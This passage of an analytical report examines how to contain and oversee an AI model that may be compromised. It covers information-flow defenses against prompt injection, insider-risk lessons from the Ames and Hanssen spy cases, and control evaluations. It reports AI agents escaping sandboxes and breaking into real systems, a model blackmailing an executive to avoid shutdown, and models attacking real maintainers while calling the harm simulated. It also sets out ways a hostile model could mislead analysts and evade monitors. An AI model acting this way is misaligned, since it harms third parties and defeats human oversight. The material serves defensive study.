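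The company can deal with this by treating the model as low-integrity from the start. This changes nothing for a model that reads logs all night, but an assistant that acts only on a manager's typed instructions would be much more restricted, because a person would then have to approve every consequential step.

### FIDES: security at a price

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built by Microsoft researchers that follows a version of Biba's rule. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If the model's context contains untrusted data, its next request is also treated as untrusted, and an ordinary program blocks it if the requested action is consequential.

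An agent that read a single email from a stranger could then do very little for the rest of its task. To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted material under a label and gives the main model only the label. The main model can pass the material on without reading it. If the task requires information from the material, the main model can send a question to a second model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and the policy may then allow a consequential action that depends on the answer. This is a limited kind of endorsement, because the untrusted text can influence the main model only through that one answer.

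Suppose a traveler asks an agent to book a particular hotel if its rating is above 4. The second model reads the reviews and answers "yes", and the main model makes the booking. Instructions hidden in a review can't make the agent send money or book somewhere else, but they can still change the second model's answer from "no" to "yes".

That does little to help the security team, whose main question about each server also has a yes-or-no answer. An intruder only needs to change "infected" to "clean". Zhou and Zhang make a similar point about asking whether somebody has approved a draft for release outside the company. The answer contains very little information but may decide whether confidential data get out. They conclude that a system must also check whether the source of an answer has the authority to settle the question.

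Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, with 36 goals for an attacker. In tests with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without policy checks carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES.

The main difference was how much work the agents could still do. The table shows the share of tasks they completed with a stronger model, o1, when nobody was attacking.

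| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The checks reduced the ordinary agent's average success across the four areas from 84% to 44%. FIDES recovered part of the loss, reaching 61%. With GPT-4o, it had reached only 50%. Both models are old now, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes in handling the sealed material. But better models can't recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

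Costa and colleagues also designed FIDES on the assumption that the model can be trusted. They consider only attackers who tamper with the data it reads, whereas *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about the model's aims. FIDES is strong evidence that a system can resist prompt injection, but it has not been tested against a model compromised by its training.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that most evaluations of such systems use attacks devised before the defense existed. Researchers reported excellent results on the same kind of test for defenses inside the model, but attackers who knew how those defenses worked later broke twelve of them, most with success rates above 90%.

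The group therefore attacked another monitor, Progent, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. Progent lowered the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack the researchers designed specifically against Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The drawbacks were again large. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and it needed about fifteen times as many language model calls per task.

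This is encouraging but limited evidence. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and they acknowledge that their special attack may have been weak. Disguising the attack's request to get past Progent may also have made the agent less likely to follow it.

### Whether capable models will escape

A more capable model might find a flaw in the monitor or a way around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers this objection, using the Hugging Face break-in as its test case. OpenAI had put the agents in separate, restricted environments, but they all had access to a shared service because they needed to download software packages. The agents used this service to reach the internet and communicate with one another. They broke into Hugging Face and also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

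The paper replies that the protections failed because OpenAI had not fully applied the established principles, so the incident doesn't show that containment can't work. Nothing checked the requests that the package service made on the agents' behalf, so mediation was incomplete. The service's shared storage let information pass between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Agents that needed only software packages could also reach much of the internet, which violated least privilege.

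This explains the incident well but offers only limited reassurance about the next one. After any escape, an expert can probably name a principle that the designers broke. But the designers have to find the gap before the model does. By the paper's own account, this is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

The company's network could easily have such a gap. Suppose the model is allowed to write support tickets, and an old script isolates any machine that appears in an urgent ticket. The model can then disconnect the payroll server by mentioning it in an urgent ticket, and the monitor will never receive a request to isolate the server.

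The paper's better argument is that people can inspect and improve a policy in ways they can't with a model. They can read the rule behind each decision and compare the monitor with its specification. If they remove a permission and the monitor works correctly, they know they haven't allowed anything new, which retraining the model can't guarantee. When the team discovers the old script, it can take away the model's permission to mark tickets as urgent without worrying that the change allows something else.

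Containment therefore seems most dependable when the model has few permissions and few shared services. An adviser that only reads logs and writes text needs little access, so it should be easier to contain than an agent with dozens of tools. But these mechanisms don't protect the people who read what it writes.

### The unguarded text channel

Even if containment stops every action the policy forbids, the model can still falsely tell the analyst that server 14 is clean. This requires no tool call, so the monitor has nothing to block, and the infected server stays connected.

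The designers of these systems acknowledge this limit. By default, FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential. One AgentDojo attack tries to make an AI travel agent recommend a certain place as gorgeous and worth a visit. Costa and colleagues don't count this as a successful attack because it changes only the agent's text, not its actions. This scoring is reasonable for a system that protects actions, but the traveler may still book the trip because of the recommendation.

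Mellafe Zuvic likewise notes that ScopeGate doesn't restrict text returned to a user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves hallucination, flattery and deception outside its scope. Narisetty and colleagues include misleading summaries among the harms that would remain even if every monitor worked, and they expect the problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

The company could extend Biba's rule from actions to text. If it blocked every statement that depended on untrusted data, the analyst would get no summaries of the logs. Costa and colleagues suggest a milder option, marking such text on the screen as untrusted. But nearly everything the model writes about an intrusion depends on logs that an intruder may have touched, so nearly every sentence would be marked, and the marks would not help the analyst decide which sentences to doubt.

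Security engineers call this problem label explosion. A language model combines all its inputs, and current methods can't reliably tell which of them produced a particular sentence, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* offers a possible remedy, which is to remove an input and see whether the result changes. For example, the team could run the model again without the user names from failed logins. If the model's verdict on server 14 changes from "clean" to "infected", somebody should look at those user names.

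This test could expose a planted log line, but it would probably miss a bias from training, because that bias would affect the answer with or without the user names. It also multiplies the computation needed for each recommendation by the number of inputs the team wants to test.

### Approving an action on the model's word

The monitor won't isolate a server until the analyst approves, but the analyst often relies mainly on the model's own written reasons. By advising the analyst, the model helps to obtain the permission it needs to act. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that this danger is real.

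Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many approval prompts stop considering them properly. Narisetty and colleagues see the same problem in tasks where untrusted content has to lead to an action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar because an email asks for one. The usual answer is to ask the user to endorse the action, but an attacker can then try to deceive the user. They regard working out which of these tasks can be made secure as the deepest open problem in the field.

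A compromised model can worsen the analyst's fatigue because it controls the timing and number of its requests. It could send thirty reasonable requests in the hour before a harmful one. The monitor could limit requests per hour, but during a real attack that limit might hold back the request the analyst most needs to see.

Zhou and Zhang suggest reducing prompts by reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and by grouping related operations into one request with a clear scope. An analyst who has approved the isolation of server 14 shouldn't have to approve each technical step separately. Grouping is riskier if the items involve separate decisions. If a request to isolate twelve servers includes one that shouldn't be isolated, an analyst who checks three at random has only a one-in-four chance of checking that one.

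The content of approval screens matters as well as their number. Ordinary software can write it instead of the model, using the details of the requested action and facts from the company's own records. The model might describe its request as "contain a compromised host", while the screen shows that the action will disconnect server 14, that this server runs payroll, and that the next payment run starts in five hours. The analyst can then see what the action would do without relying on the model's description.

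The system must also carry out exactly what the analyst approved. In Zhou and Zhang's SUDP design, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and a separate program holds the passwords and executes only the operation that matches the description. So the model can't get approval to isolate a test server and then use that approval to isolate the payroll server.

These screens only partly answer the objection about the model's description. They can reliably show what an action will do, but the analyst also has to know whether it is justified. The company's inventory doesn't show whether an intruder is on server 14. The screen could show log entries from the server, but if the model selects them, it can leave out the ones that matter. A fixed search, such as one that always shows every login from outside the company in the past day, would be safer. However, the intruder may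 have written some of those entries, and the analyst still needs time to read them.

The company's records must also be independent of the model. If the model maintains the inventory, it can change the payroll server's description to "test machine" weeks before it asks to isolate the server. Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of the policy may come from the model should therefore also apply to the facts on the approval screen.

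Approval screens also don't help with omissions, because a model that dismisses an alert and leaves a suspicious server connected makes no request. The company could require a person's approval for dismissing a server alert, as it does for isolating a server. But every server alert would then reach the analyst, including the false alarms the company had hoped the model would handle.

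## Managing the model as an insider

Permissions can stop a model from disconnecting a server, but the analyst still needs its advice on which servers to disconnect. Employers have long had the same problem with people. An intelligence service that wants to know whether its foreign sources are genuine has to ask the officers who know those sources, and one of those officers may be working for the other side. Personnel security is the set of practices that lets an organization rely on people who might be disloyal.

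### Insider risk without malice

Under most official definitions, an insider is anyone with authorized access, and insider risk is the chance that this access leads to harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the U.S. National Insider Threat Task Force, whose definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". That definition therefore covers both a clerk who sends a confidential file to the wrong address and a spy who photographs it.

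Martin and Mercer define an insider more narrowly, as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's authority on personnel security used to define the term similarly. Since 2023 it has applied the word to everyone with access or inside knowledge, and it calls the dangerous minority "insider threats".

The broad definition suits the network example better because the company can tell from the model's account that it is an insider. The company can then take precautions without knowing whether the model is compromised and without accusing anyone.

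Pistillo and colleagues add that access can include a special understanding of the organization. A model that can look up a year of alerts and responses could work out which alerts the analysts usually skip.

### The usual measures

*Vetting* takes place before an employer grants access and typically covers a person's identity, work history, criminal record and finances. It can't guarantee that someone will stay loyal, and Martin and Mercer point out that most known insiders turned against their employers only after joining. Employers with secrets to protect therefore also use *monitoring*, such as reviewing what employees look up on their computers, and *reinvestigation*, which repeats the background check every few years.

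*Need-to-know* limits the information people receive to what their work requires, much as least privilege limits a program's permissions. These limits tend to weaken over time, as employees who change jobs often keep their old access because nobody cancels it. Security specialists call this privilege creep.

*Separation of duties* divides a process so that nobody can complete it alone. In a purchasing department, one employee might order goods, another confirm their arrival and a third pay the bill. Under the *two-person rule*, two people must take part in the same step. Saltzer and Schroeder mention defense systems that fire a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command.

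Both arrangements force a dishonest employee to find an accomplice, which is risky because the colleague they approach may report them. They work less well if the second person has no independent information. For example, if two analysts must approve the isolation of the payroll server but both have read only the model's summary, both approvals rest on the model's opinion.

*Damage assessment* begins once an organization has found a traitor. Investigators determine what the insider revealed or changed, and what they led other people to believe.

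### Ames and Hanssen

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in 1994. He headed the counterintelligence branch of the CIA's Soviet operations, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). His job included judging whether Soviet sources were genuine and whether the KGB had discovered them.

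In June 1985, Ames gave the KGB documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. He did this partly to protect himself, since those sources were in the best position to expose him. That summer the CIA chose him as one of three officers to question a KGB defector, and he told the KGB everything the defector said. He later offered to set up a group to review all of the CIA's Soviet cases for signs of betrayal.

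Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as changes in pulse, while a person answers questions. In 1986 he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He said his work made him think about such approaches, and the examiner passed him. In 1991 he reacted to a question about hidden foreign contacts, but he passed four days later with a different examiner.

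The CIA also had evidence about his money. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year and had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. A colleague reported his unexplained wealth in November 1989, but the investigator on the case soon left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. In a 1991 background check, several colleagues expressed doubts about him. The CIA's security office received the results on the day of his first polygraph session that year, too late for the examiner to use them.

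The evidence against Ames was therefore scattered among people who didn't combine it. When he passed the polygraph, investigators became less suspicious of him, although passing is no evidence of loyalty if a spy can do it as easily as an honest person. They put the inquiry on hold that fall. The following year, bank records showed deposits of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, faced hardly any checks. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) found that in 25 years he never took a polygraph test or filled in a financial disclosure form, and was reinvestigated only once. He repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to see whether he was under suspicion. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after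 an allegation of wrongdoing.

Hanssen once broke into his colleagues' computer files and then reported it himself, claiming he had been demonstrating a security weakness. His superiors believed him. When the FBI tried to find out who could have betrayed two of its best sources, it couldn't list the employees who had known about them, because it had kept poor records and ignored need-to-know rules.

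Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A convicted spy's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but he did stop in 1991, when he knew of a new hunt for spies. The Soviet Union was also collapsing at the time, which gave him another reason to stop.

More testing would have had drawbacks too. After Ames's arrest, FBI leaders rejected random polygraph tests largely because they feared accusing innocent people. In the Ames case, investigators counted 198 CIA employees who had known about the betrayed sources. Suppose one of them was a spy, and all of them took a test that catches four spies out of five but also flags one innocent person in ten. The test would flag about 20 innocent people and might still miss the spy.

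The FBI made such a mistake without a polygraph. While looking for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen, it pursued an innocent CIA officer for years and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated him as guilty. Several senior managers doubted the conclusion but let the report go ahead.

### An expert among the suspects

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two U.S. senators, killing five people. The FBI needed anthrax specialists to help analyze the letters, but the specialists were also natural suspects because few people had the skill and access to produce such spores.

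One of them was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He examined material from one of the letters, advised the investigators, and gave them samples of the anthrax he worked with to compare with the spores in the letters.

The FBI later suspected Ivins himself. A sample he submitted in April 2002 lacked genetic variants that the FBI had found in the letters and later found in his flask. Investigators took this as a sign that he had tried to mislead them. However, a university laboratory in Arizona had kept a duplicate of an earlier sample from him, and that earlier sample did contain the variants.

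Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010. In 2011 a National Academies panel reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It also found that the link to Ivins's flask was less conclusive than the department had stated.

The FBI should not have relied on Ivins, a possible suspect, to choose and prepare the evidence. A guilty expert could have substituted a harmless sample, so a sample Ivins prepared could not have cleared him even if he was innocent. The Arizona duplicate was valuable because Ivins no longer controlled it. The company can ask the model to interpret the logs, but it should likewise keep a copy whose contents the model can't select or change.

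### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence services have a method for using information from doubtful sources. The *Admiralty code*, named after British naval intelligence, gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for a report whose truth nobody can judge.

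The security team could grade reports this way:

| Report | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer with a good record says that server 9 restarted last night, but its records show no restart | B4 | Usually reliable source, doubtful report |
| The model says that server 14 is clean, and nobody has checked | F6 | No basis for judging either |
| The model says that server 14 is infected, and an analyst finds the intruder's program on it | F1 | Unknown source, confirmed report |

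The team can act on the F1 report without deciding whether the model is loyal. The confirmation does not justify raising the model's letter to A, because a patient enemy also sends true reports and the single letter has to cover loyalty as well as competence. The team could give the model a B for routine laptop alerts, where an enemy would gain little by lying, and an F for anything that affects payroll.

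*Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) discusses evidence that people tend to match the code's two grades, so that a good source gets a good number almost automatically. An analyst who likes the model might grade an unchecked report B2 when its content deserves a 6. The team could reduce this risk by having someone grade the content before learning who supplied it.

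Grades also have to reach the people who use the report. Ames's betrayal let Moscow pass the CIA selected information through sources it controlled. CIA rules allowed officers to distribute information from double agents if they clearly labeled it as such. But Deutch (1995), in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, disclosed that the agency had distributed some reports without telling readers that it knew or suspected Moscow controlled the sources. Time's *The CIA* reports that the practice continued after CIA officials discovered the ruse in 1991.

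The company could easily repeat this mistake. An analyst might copy the model's verdict into a weekly report without mentioning that nobody checked it. Managers who read the report would then think the security team had established that server 14 is clean.

### Reopening judgments the insider shaped

The CIA spent about a year and a half assessing the damage Ames had done. According to a declassified CIA document, part of the assessment team's plan was to review reports from sources Ames had exposed, look for signs that Moscow had altered the sources' information after the exposure, and then work out the effects with the people who had read the reports.

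According to Risen's *Spy's Treason Had Far-Reaching Effects On U.S. Foreign Policies*, the team found 35 reports from known double agents that lacked proper labels and another 60 from sources the CIA had some suspicions about. Three of the 95 had gone to the president.

It was much harder to tell what difference the false information had made. According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), the assessment confirmed that it had contributed to overestimates of Russian military strength. Senator Arlen Specter said it might have led to billions of dollars of spending on unnecessary weapons. Intelligence officials rejected this, arguing that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon on one spy's word. Deutch said the effect on some weapons programs was negligible and on others measurable "but only on the margin".

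The CIA's inspector general held three former directors personally responsible for the doubtful reports that reached the White House. The three replied in a joint protest, described in the Los Angeles Times' *The CIA*, that they had no way of knowing Moscow controlled the sources.

A company that found its model compromised after six months would face a similar job. At forty server alerts a night, that would be about 7,200 decisions. If the model had in effect decided 72% of them, as in the earlier example, the team would need to recheck nearly 5,200. At twenty minutes each, the rechecks would take one analyst about 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

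The team should start with the servers the model labeled clean, because an intruder may still be on them. It should then reconsider decisions based on those assessments, such as a manager's choice to postpone a security upgrade. Both steps require records that the model cannot edit, showing what it advised, what evidence it had and who acted on the advice.

### Proposals to treat AI models as insiders

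Two proposals would extend such measures to AI models. In 2025 Martin and Mercer set out counterparts to most of the measures organizations use on people. For example, published documents about a model's abilities and limits could serve as its résumé, and public bodies could keep something like a criminal record of its past wrongdoing.

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, wrote their memo for the U.S. government in June 2026. They point out that most official insider programs define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so the programs may not cover AI models. But models are now used on classified networks, and the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users.

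The memo recommends testing each model under hostile conditions in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past both. It also calls for a list of behaviors that would disqualify a model from access, and a procedure for removing that access promptly.

The table combines measures from both proposals with the main difficulty of each.

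| Measure for people | Counterpart for a model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Tests and a review of its training before deployment | It may behave differently if it detects a test |
| Reinvestigation | New tests after every update | The supplier may change it without telling the customer |
| Monitoring | Records of its actions and advice | False advice can look normal |
| Need-to-know | Access only to the data for the current task | Companies often use models because they can read everything |
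| Checks by colleagues | Review by a model from another supplier | Both models may read the same planted text |
| Disciplinary action | Withdrawing the model | The threat may not deter it |

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI models functionally indistinguishable from the risk from people. Their evidence comes mainly from experiments in which models leaked information, sabotaged work or lied to their overseers. They acknowledge that such experiments don't show how models will behave in ordinary use. The memo makes a persuasive case that an insider program should cover models, but that case doesn't depend on the two risks being the same.

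The harms on the memo's list, such as leaks, sabotage and theft, are also mostly things a model does as an actor. Graves pays more attention to the model's role as an adviser. She proposes a counterintelligence officer for AI who would work for the intelligence agency, not the model's supplier. The officer would track which reports each model helped shape and check whether it behaved differently in high-stakes work than in routine work. For the security team, that check would mean comparing the model's advice on payroll nights with its advice on other nights.

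Graves also wants agencies to recheck models whenever there is a change in the threats, the training process or the known ways that models fail. A fixed schedule like the CIA's five-year polygraph cycle would be far too slow for a model whose supplier may replace it several times a year.

### Where a model differs from an employee

The two-person rule assumes that the two people have separate loyalties. Two copies of one model have the same training and may carry the same hidden trigger, so having one approve the other's work adds little protection. A human spy who asked hundreds of colleagues to join a break-in would almost certainly meet someone who reported it. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents joined in, and the Sol agent that later reviewed another agent's misleading account for METR did not correct it.

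Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different suppliers to check each other, much as colleagues might notice that a coworker is behaving oddly. This removes some shared faults, but the models may have learned from similar text and so have others in common. The two-person rule for the payroll server is therefore safest when at least one person has looked at evidence that neither model selected.

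Sanctions are also less useful against a model. Hanssen could weigh the money against the risk of prison, but a model with a hidden trigger, or one that follows a planted instruction, may not weigh the consequences. If a model does weigh them, a threat can backfire. Graves describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

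Most of the 16 models that Anthropic tested in similar setups showed some tendency to blackmail. By May 2026 the company had reported a rate near zero for a later Claude model. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that threatening to withdraw a model will make it behave. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the people who might manipulate a model, by convincing them that they will fail and that the organization will expose them.

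In other ways, a model is much easier to investigate than a person. Investigators can copy a model and question each copy without the others knowing, which the CIA couldn't do with Ames. A company that has saved the exact version of the model and everything it read can also rerun an old case, changing one detail at a time. Suppose the model classifies server 14 as infected when the payroll run is a week away, but as clean when the run is tonight. If all the other evidence is the same, the team has good reason to investigate.

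The team would need to repeat each version many times, because a model can give different answers to the same question by chance. A fault that affects every version would also go unnoticed unless the team compared the answers with another source. Comparing answers this way could also greatly shorten a damage assessment. Suppose a model from another supplier reviews the 7,200 old alerts and disagrees with 5% of the verdicts. Checking those 360 cases would take one analyst three weeks. Any error that both models made would remain, so the team should also check a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

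Researchers can also partly inspect what happens inside a model. Graves discusses a method from Anthropic that translates a model's internal number patterns into ordinary language. It suggested that two Claude models believed more often than they said in their answers that they were being tested. In another case, a model cheated on a training task, and the method indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. The translation is only partial, and customers who use a model through its supplier's service would normally depend on the supplier to run the inspection.

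A false alarm about a model also does less harm than one about an employee. The innocent CIA officer lived under suspicion for years, whereas a company that suspends a sound model for a week loses a week of the model's work. The company can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need against an employee. But if its analysts can no longer do the job without the model, even a short suspension may do more harm than the company can accept.

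### Whether visible distrust lowers cooperation

Checks can make honest people less helpful. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this with pairs of participants. One participant, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require a minimum contribution or leave the amount up to the agent.

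When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave about 23 on average if the principal left them free, but only about 17.5 if the principal imposed it. Some agents who would have given more than the minimum apparently took the requirement as a sign of distrust. The effect disappeared when the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the minimum. With a minimum of 20, agents gave about the same on average whether or not the principal imposed it, because the extra points from the least generous agents roughly offset what the others held back.

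Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with 476 people. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that these were usually too small to cancel out its benefits.

In the network example, the analysts are the most likely to resent the checks, because a company that records every approval and requires a second signature is monitoring its staff as well as its model. Applying the same rule to everyone may help, since the agents in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment reacted badly only when the principal had chosen to control them.

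A language model learns from human writing and can react to how people address it, even though it has no obvious reason to feel insulted. Martin and Mercer cite research in which flattery and courtesy improved models' answers. According to Graves, Anthropic now attributes the blackmail to stories Claude had absorbed about machines that resist being shut down. A prompt that describes the model as a suspected traitor might lead it to act like one, though neither finding shows that ordinary monitoring has this effect.

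The greater danger is that a model will cooperate only while it expects someone to check. The team can make this harder by choosing its eight nightly investigations at random, without telling the model which ones. A compromised model would then risk exposure whenever it lied, including on payroll night.

The company can also measure how distrust affects the model's advice. It could give the model several hundred old alerts with known answers, once with a notice that analysts will check every verdict and once without. If the notice makes the advice worse, the company can reword or remove the notice. If the notice makes the advice better, the model works less carefully when it isn't told that its work will be checked, and the team should find out why before relying on it again.

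## Testing a system on the assumption that its model is hostile

A compromised model that expects a check can behave well until the check is over, so good behavior during a check is weak evidence that a model is safe. In a *control evaluation*, testers instead assume that the model is working against its users and find out whether the system would still prevent serious harm. The system includes the model's permissions, the monitors that watch it and the people who approve its requests.

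### Whether the model would try, and whether it would succeed

Many safety tests check whether a model is inclined to behave well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models would sabotage safety research. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, confirmed no sabotage, although they saw frequent refusals to do the work. This is evidence about what the models were inclined to do, but not about how much damage they could have done.

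To run a control evaluation, the company in the network example could build a copy of its network and put an intruder's program on one server. Testers would tell the model to keep that server connected, or to take payroll offline, with every safeguard switched on. They would count its successes, then give the model its normal job and measure how much useful work the same system does. The result would have this form:

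*If this model tried to cause this harm in this system, it would succeed in at most a certain share of attempts, and the system would still do a certain amount of useful work.*

The part about useful work is necessary because a system that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. The measured success rate is only an estimate. If the model fails in each of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be 3%, since a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty.

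The answers to the two questions can differ widely. In a test that AISI reported in December 2026, researchers told models to try to leave a *sandbox*, a restricted environment, while a monitor watched their actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). For earlier models the figure was below 15%. If Mythos 5.2 refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs in the weakest one. A control evaluation would use the 45% figure, because nobody can count on a hostile model to refuse. The researchers tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

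Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also separates the two questions. It rates severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behavior and that the company has missed as "very unlikely". If a model were misaligned in this way, the report rates it only "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be mitigated. By these ratings, Anthropic is more confident in its models' aims than in its ability to contain a model with bad ones.

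### What the result takes for granted

A control evaluation supports its conclusion only if several other things are true:

- The testers chose the right harms. A test of whether the model can disconnect the payroll server doesn't cover whether it can talk an analyst into doing so.
- The attacker in the test was at least as capable as the real one would be. Anthropic's report acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.
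- The real system matches the one in the test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left it open, and the models broke into real companies' systems.
- The records are accurate. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that if a model may be an adversary, its transcripts are untrusted input, and the software that records and displays them is critical to security.
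- The people and monitors do as well in daily use as they did in the test.
- The supplier hasn't changed the model since.

The assumption about monitors failed when Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident because they concluded from that reasoning that the targets were simulated, and an analyst who trusts a model's advice can be misled in the same way.

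Customers usually can't check these assumptions themselves, and outside reviewers may not be able to either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

### Why advice is harder to score than actions

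Testers can see whether a model left its sandbox. If the model falsely reports that server 14 is clean, they also have to find out what the analyst did with the report and what the analyst would have done without it.

Suppose testers infect 100 servers. Analysts working alone leave 30 of them connected, analysts with an honest model leave 5, and analysts with a hostile model leave 60. The hostile model therefore causes analysts to leave 30 more infected servers connected than they would with no model, and 55 more than they would with an honest one. The company needs the first number to decide whether to use a model at all, and the second to judge how much it would lose if an honest model became hostile.

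Analysts can also behave differently in a test. If they know that the model has been set up to act as an enemy, they will check its advice more carefully than they would on a real shift at three in the morning. The testers could hide the model's role from them, as researchers did in the experiments on reliance described earlier, but probably not many times with the same team.

Some harm comes too late for the test to record. An intruder may wait three months before using a server that the model called clean. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covers harm that builds up over many sessions or begins only after a hidden trigger. Chu classified the papers alone, and newer tests may exist because the search ended in April 2026.

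Deliberately bad advice can also look like honest error. The testers know which mistakes are deliberate because they told the model to make them, but the safeguards they are testing don't have that information. If an honest model gets 5% of verdicts wrong, it will make about 50 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, and chance alone will usually put the number anywhere from 36 to 64. A hostile model that adds five lies will make about 55, so a safeguard that only counts errors won't detect the lies, even though one of them may concern the payroll server. The testers should therefore score each lie by the damage it would do, which requires them to estimate what every server is worth to an intruder.

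### What a model says and what it does

In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network as an exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

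In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted that run from just before the attack, using simulated tools so that nothing could reach the real internet. The model was working from a summary of its earlier steps, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

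With about four additions, the model described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. A section explicitly telling it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 samples. The model therefore responded much better to a prohibition than to evidence of harm.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models each did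 so in 8% of runs or fewer.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, probably because it was trying to finish its task. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

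Anthropic found something similar in another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Copies of the model that were shown single pieces of evidence, without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognize a real system than the copy carrying out the attack. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic first reported that Claude attacked because it believed its targets were simulated. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

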